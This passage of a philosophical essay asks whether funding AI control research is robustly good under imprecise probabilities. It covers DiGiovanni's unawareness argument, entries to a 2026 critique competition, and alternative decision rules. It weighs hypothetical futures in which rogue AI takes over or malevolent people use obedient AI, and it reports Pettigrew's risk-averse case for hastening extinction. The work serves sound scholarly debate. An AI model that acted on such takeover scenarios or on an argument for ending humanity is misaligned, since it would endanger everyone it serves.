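Linking the values makes more difference to the argument. Suppose Benevolent is always between 0.2 and 1 unit better than Rogue. Benevolent is then worth between 0.2 and 1 when Rogue is worth 0, and between 1.2 and 2 when Rogue is worth 1. Each future can still take any value in DiGiovanni's range for it, but Benevolent is now better than Rogue on every function. This rules out the combination that gave −0.0122, in which Rogue was worth 0.7 and Benevolent 0.2.

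So the ranges alone don't show that outcome robustness fails, because it fails only if the credal set includes functions on which Rogue is high and Benevolent is low. There are reasons to expect the two to rise and fall together. If it is easy to create happy minds in space, for example, both futures could contain a lot of them. But DiGiovanni also wonders whether humans are unusually stubborn about philosophy, in which case AI systems might reflect better on their values than humans would. Someone who takes that possibility seriously enough will keep functions on which Rogue is the better future, and will need to reject the link between the two values.

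The link would also make the action that shifts some probability to Malevolent robustly positive, because its benefit would be at least 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.020, and its harm at most 0.01 × 1.5, or 0.015. It would not affect the second and third pairs, where Benevolent is already better than Rogue by 0.6 and 0.5 units respectively. Confidence that benevolent humans would do better than AI systems doesn't show that control work makes benevolent humans more likely to end up in control.

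The model also assumes that the work doesn't change the value of each future. With only four futures, that is a strong assumption. For instance, methods for controlling AI systems could affect how a benevolent civilization treats those systems. If Benevolent has a 30 per cent probability and the work changes its value by 0.01, the expected value rises or falls by 0.003. That is enough to reverse the gains of +0.0005 and +0.0010, or the loss of −0.0003.

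### What would make the work robustly positive

Imagine an action that moves probability from Rogue to Benevolent and has no other effect. This is roughly what people have in mind when they say that AI safety work is obviously good. For each percentage point it moves, the gain is

0.01 × (B − R)

If the two values are independent, the gain runs from −0.008 to +0.020, so even a perfectly executed project has a value of indeterminate sign. If Benevolent is always 0.2 to 1 unit better, the gain runs from +0.002 to +0.010 and the action is robustly positive. The director wouldn't need to know how much probability the project moved, as long as the amount was above zero on every function.

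Real control work will be messier, but it could still be robustly positive if three things were true on every function in the director's credal set:

- Benevolent is at least 0.2 units better than Rogue.
- The work makes Rogue less likely.
- At least nine-tenths of the probability that leaves Rogue goes to Benevolent, and the work doesn't move any other probability.

We can check this with the least favourable values, which are 1 for Rogue, 1.2 for Benevolent, −0.5 for Malevolent and −0.2 for Other. Suppose one percentage point of probability moves out of Rogue, with nine tenths of it going to Benevolent and the rest to Malevolent. The benefit is 0.009 × 0.2 = 0.0018, and the harm is 0.001 × 1.5 = 0.0015. The net gain is small but positive, and it would be larger if some of the last tenth went to Other instead.

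A share above nine-tenths is hard to achieve for research that would also help malevolent people keep their AI systems obedient. The required share falls if the director is more confident that benevolent humans would do much better than rogue AI. With a minimum gap of 1 unit instead of 0.2, any share above six-tenths would be enough.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the director could relax the third if she knew more about where the remaining probability goes. If she knew that it never went to Malevolent, and that Other was never worse than Rogue, any share above zero would be enough. She might learn enough about coups to be confident that none of it goes to Malevolent. It is harder to be confident that Other is never worse than Rogue, because Other includes every future she has failed to imagine.

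## Considerations nobody has thought of yet

Nobody can list every way the long-run future might go, and even the futures on the director's list are rough sketches. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem, for example, might try to prevent other disasters by building superintelligent AI as fast as possible. DiGiovanni thinks people who work on AI safety may be overlooking something just as important.

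### The unawareness argument

The argument is about one kind of preference. In DiGiovanni's shorthand, a person c-prefers one action to another if her reason is an impartial altruistic comparison of their possible consequences, which counts everyone affected, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni's summary of June 2026 gives the argument three premises:

1. The normative premise: to be justified in c-preferring A to B, a person must expect that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb.
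2. The conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect that her idealized self would rate A higher than B, lower, or the same. She should not cover the gap with a precise number or force herself to make a best guess.
3. The empirical premise: for any two actions, our understanding of the consequences is that coarse, and unawareness alone is enough to make it so.

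He concludes that we aren't justified in c-preferring any action to any other. We can still act out of honesty, compassion and care for the people we love, so the director may have other reasons to make her grant.

"Expect" has a loose meaning here. The director can treat heads and tails as equally likely even though her idealized self might know how the coin will land. Similarly, if she had exactly as much reason to think her idealized self would value an action at +5 as at −5, and likewise for every other pair of opposite values, she should expect the value to be zero. DiGiovanni thinks the director actually has weighty reasons on both sides and can't tell how they balance.

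### Coarse hypotheses and the catch-all

We can still compare actions under ordinary uncertainty. Suppose one action saves two more lives than another if it rains, and one fewer if it stays dry. If dry weather is three times as likely as rain, the second action saves a quarter of a life more in expectation. The person choosing knows what she would gain or lose in either kind of weather.

The director doesn't know this when she considers a future as broad as Benevolent in DiGiovanni's model. She could divide it into narrower categories, but she would run out of time long before they were narrow enough to evaluate precisely.

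She also needs a catch-all, a hypothesis that stands for every possibility she hasn't thought of. Greaves and MacAskill suggest giving it a probability and a value, like any other possibility. In a 2021 talk, *Unawareness for Longtermists*, the philosopher Joe Roussos doubted this model because it leaves open how to choose the value. He also thought people were probably unaware of the most significant long-run effects of their actions.

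The value of the catch-all can easily change the result of the comparison. Suppose the grant adds 6 units of expected value across the futures the director has thought of, and the catch-all has a probability of 20 per cent whether or not she makes the grant. The grant then does harm overall if it lowers the average value of the catch-all by more than 30 units, which is three millionths of the difference in value between a future with an AI catastrophe and one without. The director has no obvious way to rule out such a small effect on futures she can't describe, but she has no obvious reason to expect it either, so the example doesn't show that the grant is harmful.

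In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss a way of estimating the missing value, which they take from the economists Grant and Quiggin. The director would look at how the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions turned out. If most were bad, she would expect more bad surprises. This is a sensible way to prepare for the side effects of a new drug, but nobody has a record of how attempts to improve the far future turned out.

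### A biased sample of considerations

People are more likely to discover some considerations than others. They may more readily think of possibilities that interest them, or of reasons against acting than reasons for it. Suppose there are ten considerations in favour of a project and ten against, all equally weighty. If researchers find eight of the favourable ones and four of the unfavourable ones, the project will look good, although the full set is evenly balanced.

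DiGiovanni adds that altruists have often discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, and he expects them to discover more. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits of science.

### Proposed ways out

The simplest response is to assume that the good and bad unknown effects cancel out in expectation, and so ignore them. DiGiovanni replies that a new discovery would upset this balance. If the director learned of another way for control research to backfire, she would have reason to be more pessimistic about the effects still undiscovered. She might also have some reason to be more optimistic, but the two reasons would hardly be equally strong.

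This reply isn't convincing by itself. If a coin may be biased towards heads or towards tails, the two sides can be equally likely before the first toss, even though the result will make one side more likely on the next. A commenter on *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* similarly said that people should change their estimates when they learn something and can treat genuine unknowns as zero until then.

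DiGiovanni's better answer is that the director already has evidence about the unknown effects. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen harms tend to outweigh unforeseen benefits, which is a reason for pessimism. But if people more readily notice reasons against acting, the reasons they have missed should mostly favour acting. These considerations are very unlikely to be exactly equal in strength, so the director can't assume that the unknown effects cancel.

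Perhaps she could treat the known considerations as a fair sample of all of them. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way a sample is biased is different from knowing that it is unbiased. That is true, but the size of the bias also matters. Suppose researchers know of eight reasons for a project and four against. The full set is balanced if they are twice as likely to find a favourable reason as an unfavourable one. If they know of eight for and one against, they would have to be eight times as likely. So only a large bias could reverse a very one-sided set of known considerations, unless one of the undiscovered considerations is much weightier than the rest. The known considerations about control research aren't that one-sided, since complacency, faster AI development and coups all count against it.

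Another idea is to rely on strategies that have worked before. The essayist Brian Tomasik imagined an effective altruist in 1800, who could not have foreseen the next two centuries but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom were worth promoting. DiGiovanni thinks we can explain why these helped. Over two centuries on Earth, human welfare depended mainly on economics, politics and human biology, but the welfare of everyone in a universe colonized by superintelligent AI might depend on different things. Whether these strategies helped even in the past depends on whose welfare counts, because a stable civilization also made factory farming possible.

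The history of engineering is still useful evidence about part of the director's problem. Testing has made many products safer, so it will probably prevent some accidents with AI. But this is not evidence about whether humans would run the distant future better than AI systems would. She might reply that weak evidence is better than none. DiGiovanni answers that weak evidence, like the 69th eyewitness in Schoenfield's detective story, may leave the comparison unsettled.

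Some people trust simple arguments more because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. DiGiovanni agrees that a particular effect is less likely the more steps it takes to predict, but there may be far more effects that take many steps. Suppose each step has an even chance of being right, and each effect can lead to three others. An effect ten steps away then has less than a one in 1,000 chance of happening, but there are 59,049 such effects, and on average about 58 of them will happen. To ignore them, the director would need to know that they cancel out or become less important as they spread.

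A preference for simple arguments doesn't strengthen the case for control research much, because the arguments against it are simple too. "Control methods make AI obey its owner, and some owners are dangerous" is as short as "control methods stop AI from seizing power, and that would be a disaster".

The case for preventing extinction relies on an appeal to lock-in. DiGiovanni considers this appeal one of the strongest proposals in theory, but he rejects it for reasons he illustrates with his model of control work. The remaining option is to build up the capacity of better-informed successors by saving money, doing research or recruiting people who share one's values. He divides these efforts by how much else they affect. Gaining influence over AI development has many other effects. For instance, helping the United States win the AI race might spread liberal democratic values but also make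 misaligned AI more likely.

Quietly saving money affects much less, but he still sees ways it could do harm. Other people might copy the saver and fail to fund something good and urgent. An older forum post, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, asks why future decision-makers would be any less clueless, and points out that extra resources would make their mistakes more damaging.

Saving a modest sum seems unlikely to ruin the future, but the fund will have achieved nothing if an AI catastrophe happens while the director is still waiting for better evidence. Saving is therefore useful only if she or her successors are likely to learn which projects help while there is still time to pay for them.

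### The 2026 competition and the normative premise

In summer 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Its call for papers, *CFP*, set a deadline of 14 August and named Macroscopic Ventures as the funder. The forum published selected entries during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August.

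Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced in *Results* on 29 August that Elliott Thornley had won first prize out of 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They didn't award an additional prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional essay, because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Before the results, a commenter had questioned whether DiGiovanni should judge criticism of his own work, and an organiser replied that Mogensen had not been involved in that work. But Mogensen is known for defending a similar view, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

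Several entries attacked the normative premise. One compared the altruist to a beginner at chess, who has good reason to defend her king even if she has no idea which move a grandmaster would choose. DiGiovanni has since said that this kind of objection misreads him, because he asks what a person should expect her idealized self to think and doesn't require her to know. The beginner can expect a grandmaster to approve of defending the king because it has helped in many finished games, but the director has no comparable record of outcomes to consult.

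*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* notes that the premise lets people reach the better-informed verdict indirectly. A patient does this when she trusts a surgeon whose reasoning she can't follow. But she can find out how the surgeon's earlier patients fared, and nobody has a comparable record for the director's idealized self.

Another entry questioned what impartiality requires. A judge is impartial if she is competent, careful and free from bias, and nobody expects her to trace the effects of her ruling over the next million years. This may well be a better standard for altruists. It would give the director a different reason to make the grant, but it wouldn't make the grant robustly positive, because that depends on the grant's total expected value.

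In his winning essay, Thornley accepts imprecise expected values but argues that some c-preferences are still justified. His method works on the director's figures if we add a badly run version of her grant.

| Option | Gain on the optimistic function | Gain on the pessimistic function |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Grant | +6 | −4 |
| Badly run grant | +2 | −3 |
| Toss a fair coin between the grant and the baseline | +3 | −2 |

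Neither the baseline nor the good grant beats the badly run grant on both functions, because the baseline is worse on the optimistic one and the good grant is worse on the pessimistic one. But tossing a coin between the baseline and the good grant does beat it on both. The director is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the badly run grant, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong.

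Clifton thought this was "a really neat argument", but it didn't change his mind about cluelessness. An option that is best on one probability function may be terrible on another. In his example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company is best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause is best on another. He also doubted that people could identify in practice which options Thornley's method rules out. And the method doesn't settle whether the director should make the grant, since the grant and the baseline are each best on one of her two functions.

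Magnus Vinding and a writer called Impartial Partially shared second prize. Vinding proposed that one action can be preferable to another to a greater or lesser degree. Impartial Partially defended a form of bracketing, as did another entry that took the far future into account.

### From the extinction button to a grant

In Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), passengers ride towards a country where people's views about how to do good are no better justified than the opposite views. They try to get off at the last station before the border, but nobody knows where the border is. They face a choice at each station. The first involves a button that would certainly make humanity vanish, and each later choice is less clear-cut.

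Anyone justified in thinking extinction would be bad, all things considered, is justified in refusing to press the button. So people in some conceivable situations are justified in c-preferring one action to another. Buhler calls the denial of this claim unconditional cluelessness and doesn't think DiGiovanni holds it. DiGiovanni has accepted that people with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos might be able to compare some actions. Buhler instead attributes to him expansive cluelessness, the view that in nearly every situation people alive today might face, they can't justifiably c-prefer one action to another.

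A commenter objected that the button is an easy case only because Buhler stipulates what it does, and that a real button labelled "extinction" might do something else. Buhler replied with the example of a button that stops a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. The example doesn't stipulate that the AI would succeed, but it probably would, and he thinks that is enough to justify pressing the button.

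Most of Buhler's stations concern nuclear weapons. The series below starts with his first two, and then adapts the idea to AI.

| Decision | What makes it harder than the one before |
|---|---|
| Refuse to press a button that would certainly end humanity | (Starting point: the only question is whether extinction is bad) |
| Stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone | The attack might fail, and the survivors might become more careful |
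| Stop a much weaker AI that is trying to kill everyone | The attack will probably fail, so the lesson for the survivors matters more |
| Repair a serious fault in an AI system before its release | Nobody knows whether the fault would ever cause a catastrophe |
| Pay a team to look for such faults | The team may miss some and give false reassurance, and its members would otherwise have done other work |
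| Fund control research that anyone can use | Careless companies and would-be dictators can use it too, and it may speed up AI development |
| Recruit people into AI safety | Nobody knows what they will work on, and some may end up advancing capabilities |

Buhler compares the survivors' lesson to forest fires, where putting out every small one makes the next big one worse. Suppose humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction later on. Even if surviving an attack removed that risk, it would still be better to stop any attack with more than a 10 per cent chance of success, so stopping the superintelligent AI is an easy decision. But if an attack had only a 1 per cent chance of success, it would do more good than harm if surviving it reduced the later risk from 10 per cent to just under about 9 per cent. Someone could reasonably believe that it would, given how much more cautious OpenAI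 and Anthropic became after their accidents in 2026.

So the director's judgement could already be in doubt at the third decision, yet the fourth may be easier. If the company will release the same system whether or not anyone repairs it, and nobody becomes more careless as a result, there are few ways the repair could do harm. But once she is paying for research, the outcome depends much more on how other people respond, and she has less evidence about that.

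There may be no exact point at which judgement stops being justified. In the story, a passenger called Tony always gets off well before the first realistic choice but can't say exactly where the border is. A vague border can still be real, just as some people are clearly tall and others clearly short although no exact height separates them. But if the border is vague, DiGiovanni needs a reason to place every realistic choice beyond it. Buhler thinks looking for an exception is the most promising way to challenge the argument, though he doesn't claim to have found one.

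Michael Dickens, whose entry made the judges' shortlist, sees no difference in kind between predicting the far future and predicting complicated events in the next few years. Expert forecasters do well at geopolitics even though each year is unprecedented in some ways, so he thinks we can use the same sort of judgement to look further ahead. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He thinks almost all our beliefs are imprecise, but that this rarely changes everyday decisions. If an umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, a forecast of somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent is precise enough. The director's range is a problem because it includes zero.

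Another entry argues that the benefits of some actions tend to last. Education, for example, helps people learn more and correct their mistakes, and people generally try to keep what benefits them and get rid of what harms them. This is a good reason to expect the effects of teaching someone to read to remain positive. Some safety research, such as a published test that other researchers can check and improve, might share these features. But if the research contributed to a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover, people might no longer have the power to correct their mistakes.

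*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that questions about the far future are hard, but disputes the claim that nobody could form a reasonable view of them, however carefully they investigated. This is a fair objection to expansive cluelessness, since a single realistic exception would refute the claim that no one alive today can justifiably c-prefer any action to another. But the exception might have nothing to do with AI, so the sign of AI safety work could still be indeterminate.

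The weaker claim, that nobody has shown present AI safety work to be robustly positive, doesn't depend on considerations nobody has thought of yet, because it can rest on known harms such as complacency or coups. Showing that someone can justifiably prefer one action to another would not defend a particular project against this claim.

### Why learning might be an exception

Learning is a good candidate for a realistic exception. In *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment from the discussion week, a reader asks why learning should be useful for nearly every goal except impartial altruism. The reader appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals all have reason to acquire resources, knowledge and the like. The reader also wonders whether, if altruists are clueless even about whether learning helps, an AI that wanted to maximize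 paperclips throughout the universe would be clueless about it too.

DiGiovanni had already discussed a case in which learning backfires. Someone spends her free time investigating which projects are robust to unawareness instead of thinking about virtue ethics. The investigation changes which options come to mind later, and she ends up choosing a worse one. The reader replies that learning can go wrong in any field and that people still have good reason to learn, but concedes that new information can make an imprecise estimate even less precise.

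The director's figures show why the reader's view is attractive. Suppose the grant would in fact either gain 20 units or lose 20. A 65 per cent chance of a gain gives the optimistic function's +6, and a 40 per cent chance gives the pessimistic function's −4. Before deciding, she could commission a study of whether the grant would help, and fund the work only if the study says yes. Leaving aside the cost of the study and any delay, the results would be:

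| Plan | Gain on the optimistic function | Gain on the pessimistic function |
|---|---|---|
| Make the grant now | +6 | −4 |
| Follow a study that is always right | +13 | +8 |
| Follow a study that is right 70 per cent of the time | +7 | +2 |
| Follow a study that is right half the time | +3 | −2 |

Following a study that is right 70 per cent of the time does better than either the grant or the baseline on both functions. With these figures, following the study is robustly positive whenever its accuracy is above 60 per cent, so the director doesn't need to know which of her functions is closer to the truth.

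The side effects DiGiovanni describes could still reverse the result. At 70 per cent accuracy, they would make the plan worse than the baseline if they subtracted more than 2 units on the pessimistic function. It isn't obvious that a small private study would have such large side effects, and his example of someone neglecting virtue ethics gives little reason to expect them.

The accuracy of the study is a more serious problem. The director can measure how often a study is right about whether a method catches faults that researchers have planted in a model. She can't measure how often it is right about whether the grant will improve the whole future, because she will never see enough of the future to check. Her credal set may therefore include probability functions on which the study is right only half the time, and on some of those, following it would be worse than the baseline.

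## What other decision rules say about the same intervention

As long as the sign of the grant's expected value is indeterminate, maximality permits the director to make the grant or keep the money. She still has to choose, so she may want more guidance. She could replace her credal set with a single best guess, or keep the set and adopt a decision rule that selects one option.

### A single best guess

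In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis defends using best guesses. He agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that it is too glib to put a number on every long-run effect of a donation and stop there, but he thinks the real problem is that the numbers are fragile. A credence is fragile if further thought or evidence would probably change it, and resilient if not. Lewis's credence that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future is fragile, because he expects that a week or a decade of study would change it. His uncertainty about which trivial movements cause hurricanes is resilient, because no amount of study would give him a rule for avoiding those movements.

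For Lewis, this is the main difference between complex and simple cluelessness. In either case, someone who must choose now should act on her best guess. If she has more time, she should study the fragile credences that most affect the total and that she has some hope of improving. The director would probably learn more by asking how AI companies will respond to control research than by estimating how many papers the team will write.

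Lewis's view partly answers an old complaint about precise probabilities. According to the *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019), Bayesians can perhaps describe how much evidence supports a probability, but the amount doesn't affect what they choose. On Lewis's view, it does affect one choice, whether to investigate further. When the director decides on the grant itself, though, a fragile 51 per cent counts as much as a resilient one.

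Lewis also objects that a single function on which the grant does harm can block a verdict in its favour, however many other functions support it. He could accept this if people had no idea which functions were more plausible, but he thinks they nearly always have some idea. For example, a person unsure whether the chance of rain tomorrow is 5 per cent or 70 per cent can still find one figure more reasonable than the other.

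A very wide credal set may also never narrow. Suppose it contains every possible view about a coin of unknown bias. After 100 heads in a row, most of the functions make heads very likely on the next toss. But a function that started out as if 10,000 tails had already been observed still gives heads only a 1 per cent chance, and for any longer run of heads, some other function makes heads just as unlikely. Lewis fears that the same thing would happen with questions about the long-run future, where we will get much less evidence. This is a strong objection to including every function, but the director can leave out those that respond far less to new data than her evidence warrants, though Lewis would call that ad hoc.

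His positive evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017, without doing any research, he put a 10 per cent chance on another EU country scheduling a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. No country scheduled one. He scored 0.02 on that question, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 across all his questions, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. An imprecise forecaster whose range for the referendum included figures above 50 per cent could not have said that betting against it at even odds was better than not betting.

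Like Dickens, Lewis thinks questions about the far future are harder than these but not different in kind. However, Philip Tetlock, who ran much of the research on forecasting, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

The usual objection to a best guess is that it is arbitrary. Suppose a safety project directly reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but speeds up AI by between one and 100 days, and each year of earlier AI adds 2 points of risk. The midpoint is about 50 days, which adds 0.28 points of risk, so the project does harm on balance. But we could just as well take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 10 days. That adds only 0.05 points, so the project does good on balance.

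Lewis accepts that precise probabilities have this problem too, though he thinks they are less sensitive to outliers than credal sets are. He suggests checking whether most reasonable ways of doing the calculation give the same answer, but in this case they may not. If further study were also hopeless, he would be roughly indifferent, as he is in cases of simple cluelessness. Rough indifference differs from indeterminacy because the sure benefit of repairing the hospital software would then be enough to make the grant the better choice.

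### Rules for a whole credal set

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares maximality with maximin and E-admissibility. All three rules reject an option if another has higher expected value on every probability function in the set, and they reduce to expected value theory when the set has only one member.

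E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best on at least one probability function in the set. It would forbid the badly run grant in Thornley's argument, which is never the best of the options. When the only options are the grant and the baseline, it permits the same options as maximality, so it gives the director no further guidance.

Maximin expected value ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the set. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values, and a more pessimistic person puts more weight on the lowest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret on a function is how far its expected value falls short of the best available option's on that function.

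This section tests other decision rules on the favourable case in DiGiovanni's model of control work. In that case, the work lowers the probability of Rogue by 2 percentage points and raises Benevolent by 1, Malevolent by 0.1 and Other by 0.9. The assumed starting probabilities are 0.3 for Rogue, 0.4 for Benevolent, 0.1 for Malevolent and 0.2 for Other. The hopeful and sceptical valuations below are DiGiovanni's, but the starting probabilities, the bleak valuation and all the scores are illustrative and not his.

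| Valuation | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Score for doing nothing | Score for acting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.9958 | +0.0058 |
| Sceptical | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.2578 | −0.0122 |
| Bleak | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.0725 | +0.0025 |

Each score is an expected value. On the hopeful valuation, for example, doing nothing scores (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 2.0) − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.99. The rules then give these verdicts:

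| Rule | Hopeful and sceptical only | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Maximin | Do nothing (0.27 against 0.2578) | Act (0.0725 against 0.07) |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Do nothing (0.63 against 0.6268) | Act (0.534 against 0.53) |
| Minimax regret | Do nothing (0.0058 against 0.0122) | Do nothing (0.0058 against 0.0122) |

Maximin changes its verdict because it depends on how good each option is in its worst case. When the bleak valuation is added to the set, it becomes the worst case for both options, and acting is slightly better there, so the loss of 0.0122 on the sceptical valuation no longer affects the verdict. Minimax regret and maximality depend only on the differences between the options, and the loss on the sceptical valuation is still the largest difference.

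If every future were half a unit better on the bleak valuation, the two scores would rise to 0.57 and 0.5725, and the gain from acting would still be 0.0025. But the sceptical valuation would be the worst case again, so maximin would again favour doing nothing, even though the effects of the work were the same. This dependence on levels makes sense for a family that needs enough to live on whatever happens, but less sense for a foundation whose grant can hardly affect how good the worst case is.

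The Hurwicz rule has the same weakness. With the hopeful and sceptical valuations alone, it favours acting only if the highest score gets more than about 68 per cent of the weight. Adding the bleak valuation gives acting both the higher maximum and the higher minimum, so the rule then favours acting whatever the weights.

Minimax regret depends on the extreme members of the set, which the director is least sure about including. On DiGiovanni's full ranges, the rule would favour acting, because the largest possible gain is slightly bigger than the largest possible loss. It would favour the original grant for the same reason.

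Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose the director could also fund a bolder project that gains 0.02 on the hopeful valuation, loses 0.03 on the sceptical one and makes no difference on the bleak one. The largest regret is then 0.02 for doing nothing, 0.0142 for the control work and 0.03 for the bolder project. The rule now recommends the control work, but it is hard to see why a project she rejects should affect her choice between the other two options.

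### Aiming for good enough

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine a version that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, a policy research organisation, for decisions in which analysts can't assign probabilities.

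In one application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated the policies under a range of conditions drawn from 1,611 plausible sets of assumptions, then looked for a policy with low regret across the range. Combining taxes and subsidies could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and there were large gains from scale or from trying new technologies. A government can use this result to decide which conditions to look for, even without an agreed forecast.

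The method is harder to apply to the director's choice because the verdict depends on the threshold she picks. If a score of 0.26 is good enough, doing nothing passes on two valuations and acting on one. If 0.071 is good enough, acting passes on all three and doing nothing on two. At 0.1 they tie. She could instead limit regret. With a limit of 0.01, doing nothing passes on all three valuations and acting fails on the sceptical one, but with a limit of 0.002, acting passes on two and doing nothing on one. An engineer can say how high a flood wall must be to protect a town, but nobody has a comparable reason for saying that a future scoring 0.26 is good enough.

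### Measuring how much of the set favours acting

Two of the three valuations favour acting, and perhaps that is some reason to act. The director could use Vinding's idea of degrees of preferability to say that it is.

A simple count ignores the size of the gains and losses. Two of the three valuations favour acting, but the average gain over all three is −0.0013. The count also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she replaced the sceptical valuation with two that put Benevolent at 0.20 and 0.21, the result would be a tie.

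A realistic credal set contains infinitely many functions, so the director would need to measure the set instead of counting its members. Suppose the value of Benevolent can be anything from 0.2 to 2 and the other inputs are those of the hopeful valuation. Acting is better whenever Benevolent is worth more than 1.42. Values above 1.42 make up 32 per cent of the range if equal distances count equally, but 15 per cent if equal ratios count equally, so that the step from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as the step from 1 to 2. Nothing in the model makes one measure more natural than the other.

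If the director did have a good reason to prefer one measure, she could use it to average the functions, and she would be back to a single best guess. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry about robust satisficing, that a measure of how robust an option is seems to be a probability measure under another name, which analysts were supposed to lack. They think the worry may be answerable, and they compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The comparison explains why "good enough on many functions" might be an attractive standard, but a credal set has no natural unit to count in the way an election counts voters.

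*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes another kind of graded rule, in which the decision-maker specifies how far an option that maximality permits may be from being best on some function. This could help her discard weak projects from a long list, but it doesn't help her choose between the grant and the baseline, because each is already best on some function.

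Sometimes she can compare projects without any measure. If a second project does good on every function where the control research does good, and on some others, it is more robust however she measures the set. A version of the research that is harder for careless companies to misuse might meet this condition. But this comparison doesn't show that the second project is better than doing nothing.

### Risk aversion and hastening extinction

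A person with only one probability function can also refuse to maximise expected value because she dislikes risk. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that the best choice for such a person may be to hasten human extinction.

He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. One way to calculate an expected value is to start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each step up to a better one, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory transforms these probabilities before multiplying. If the transformation is R(x) = x^1.5, a probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.35. A birdwatcher with this attitude to risk values an even chance of seeing 100 new species, and otherwise none, about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

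Pettigrew's model has four futures. A unit of value is one year of extremely happy human life, and the long futures last a billion years with ten billion people alive at a time. The last column applies R(x) = x^1.5 to his figures.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
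| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the risk-averse rule gives the miserable one nearly five times as much weight. Donating to a charity that prevents extinction makes both futures more likely. If the donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, its expected value is about a billion happy years, yet the rule ranks it below doing nothing. The rule ranks donating to a charity that works for a painless end to humanity above both.

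An earlier version of the paper, Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), says AI safety research could make the worst future more likely by giving ideas to people who want to use AI destructively.

Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may apply even to people who don't mind risk. He imagines a mountaineer leading a roped party of eight, all of whom care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury. Five would accept the risk of going on, and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who may cause others serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so anyone choosing on behalf of humanity may have to be risk-averse too.

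Pettigrew gives each future a single probability rather than an imprecise one, and preventing extinction has the higher expected value. His argument therefore can't show that safety work fails to be robustly positive. It shows that a risk-averse person might reject a project even if it is robustly positive.

One reply is that art, science and other achievements make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds that raising the happy future's value by a factor of about 2.5 for this reason reverses the result, but that a factor of 8 is not enough for a slightly more risk-averse person. Changing the probability of extinction makes no difference. Making good futures more likely relative to bad ones can reverse the result, though the shift must be much larger for more risk-averse people. The same calculation would also favour preventing extinction if the probability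 of the miserable future were one in 100 million instead of one in ten million.

Another objection is that a risk-averse rule can override what everyone affected wants. Pettigrew replies that maximising expected total welfare can do this too when people have different attitudes to risk. His reply answers the objection but doesn't show that morality requires risk aversion. Many readers will take his conclusion as a reason to reject the premises, and Pettigrew himself says he doesn't know what to conclude.

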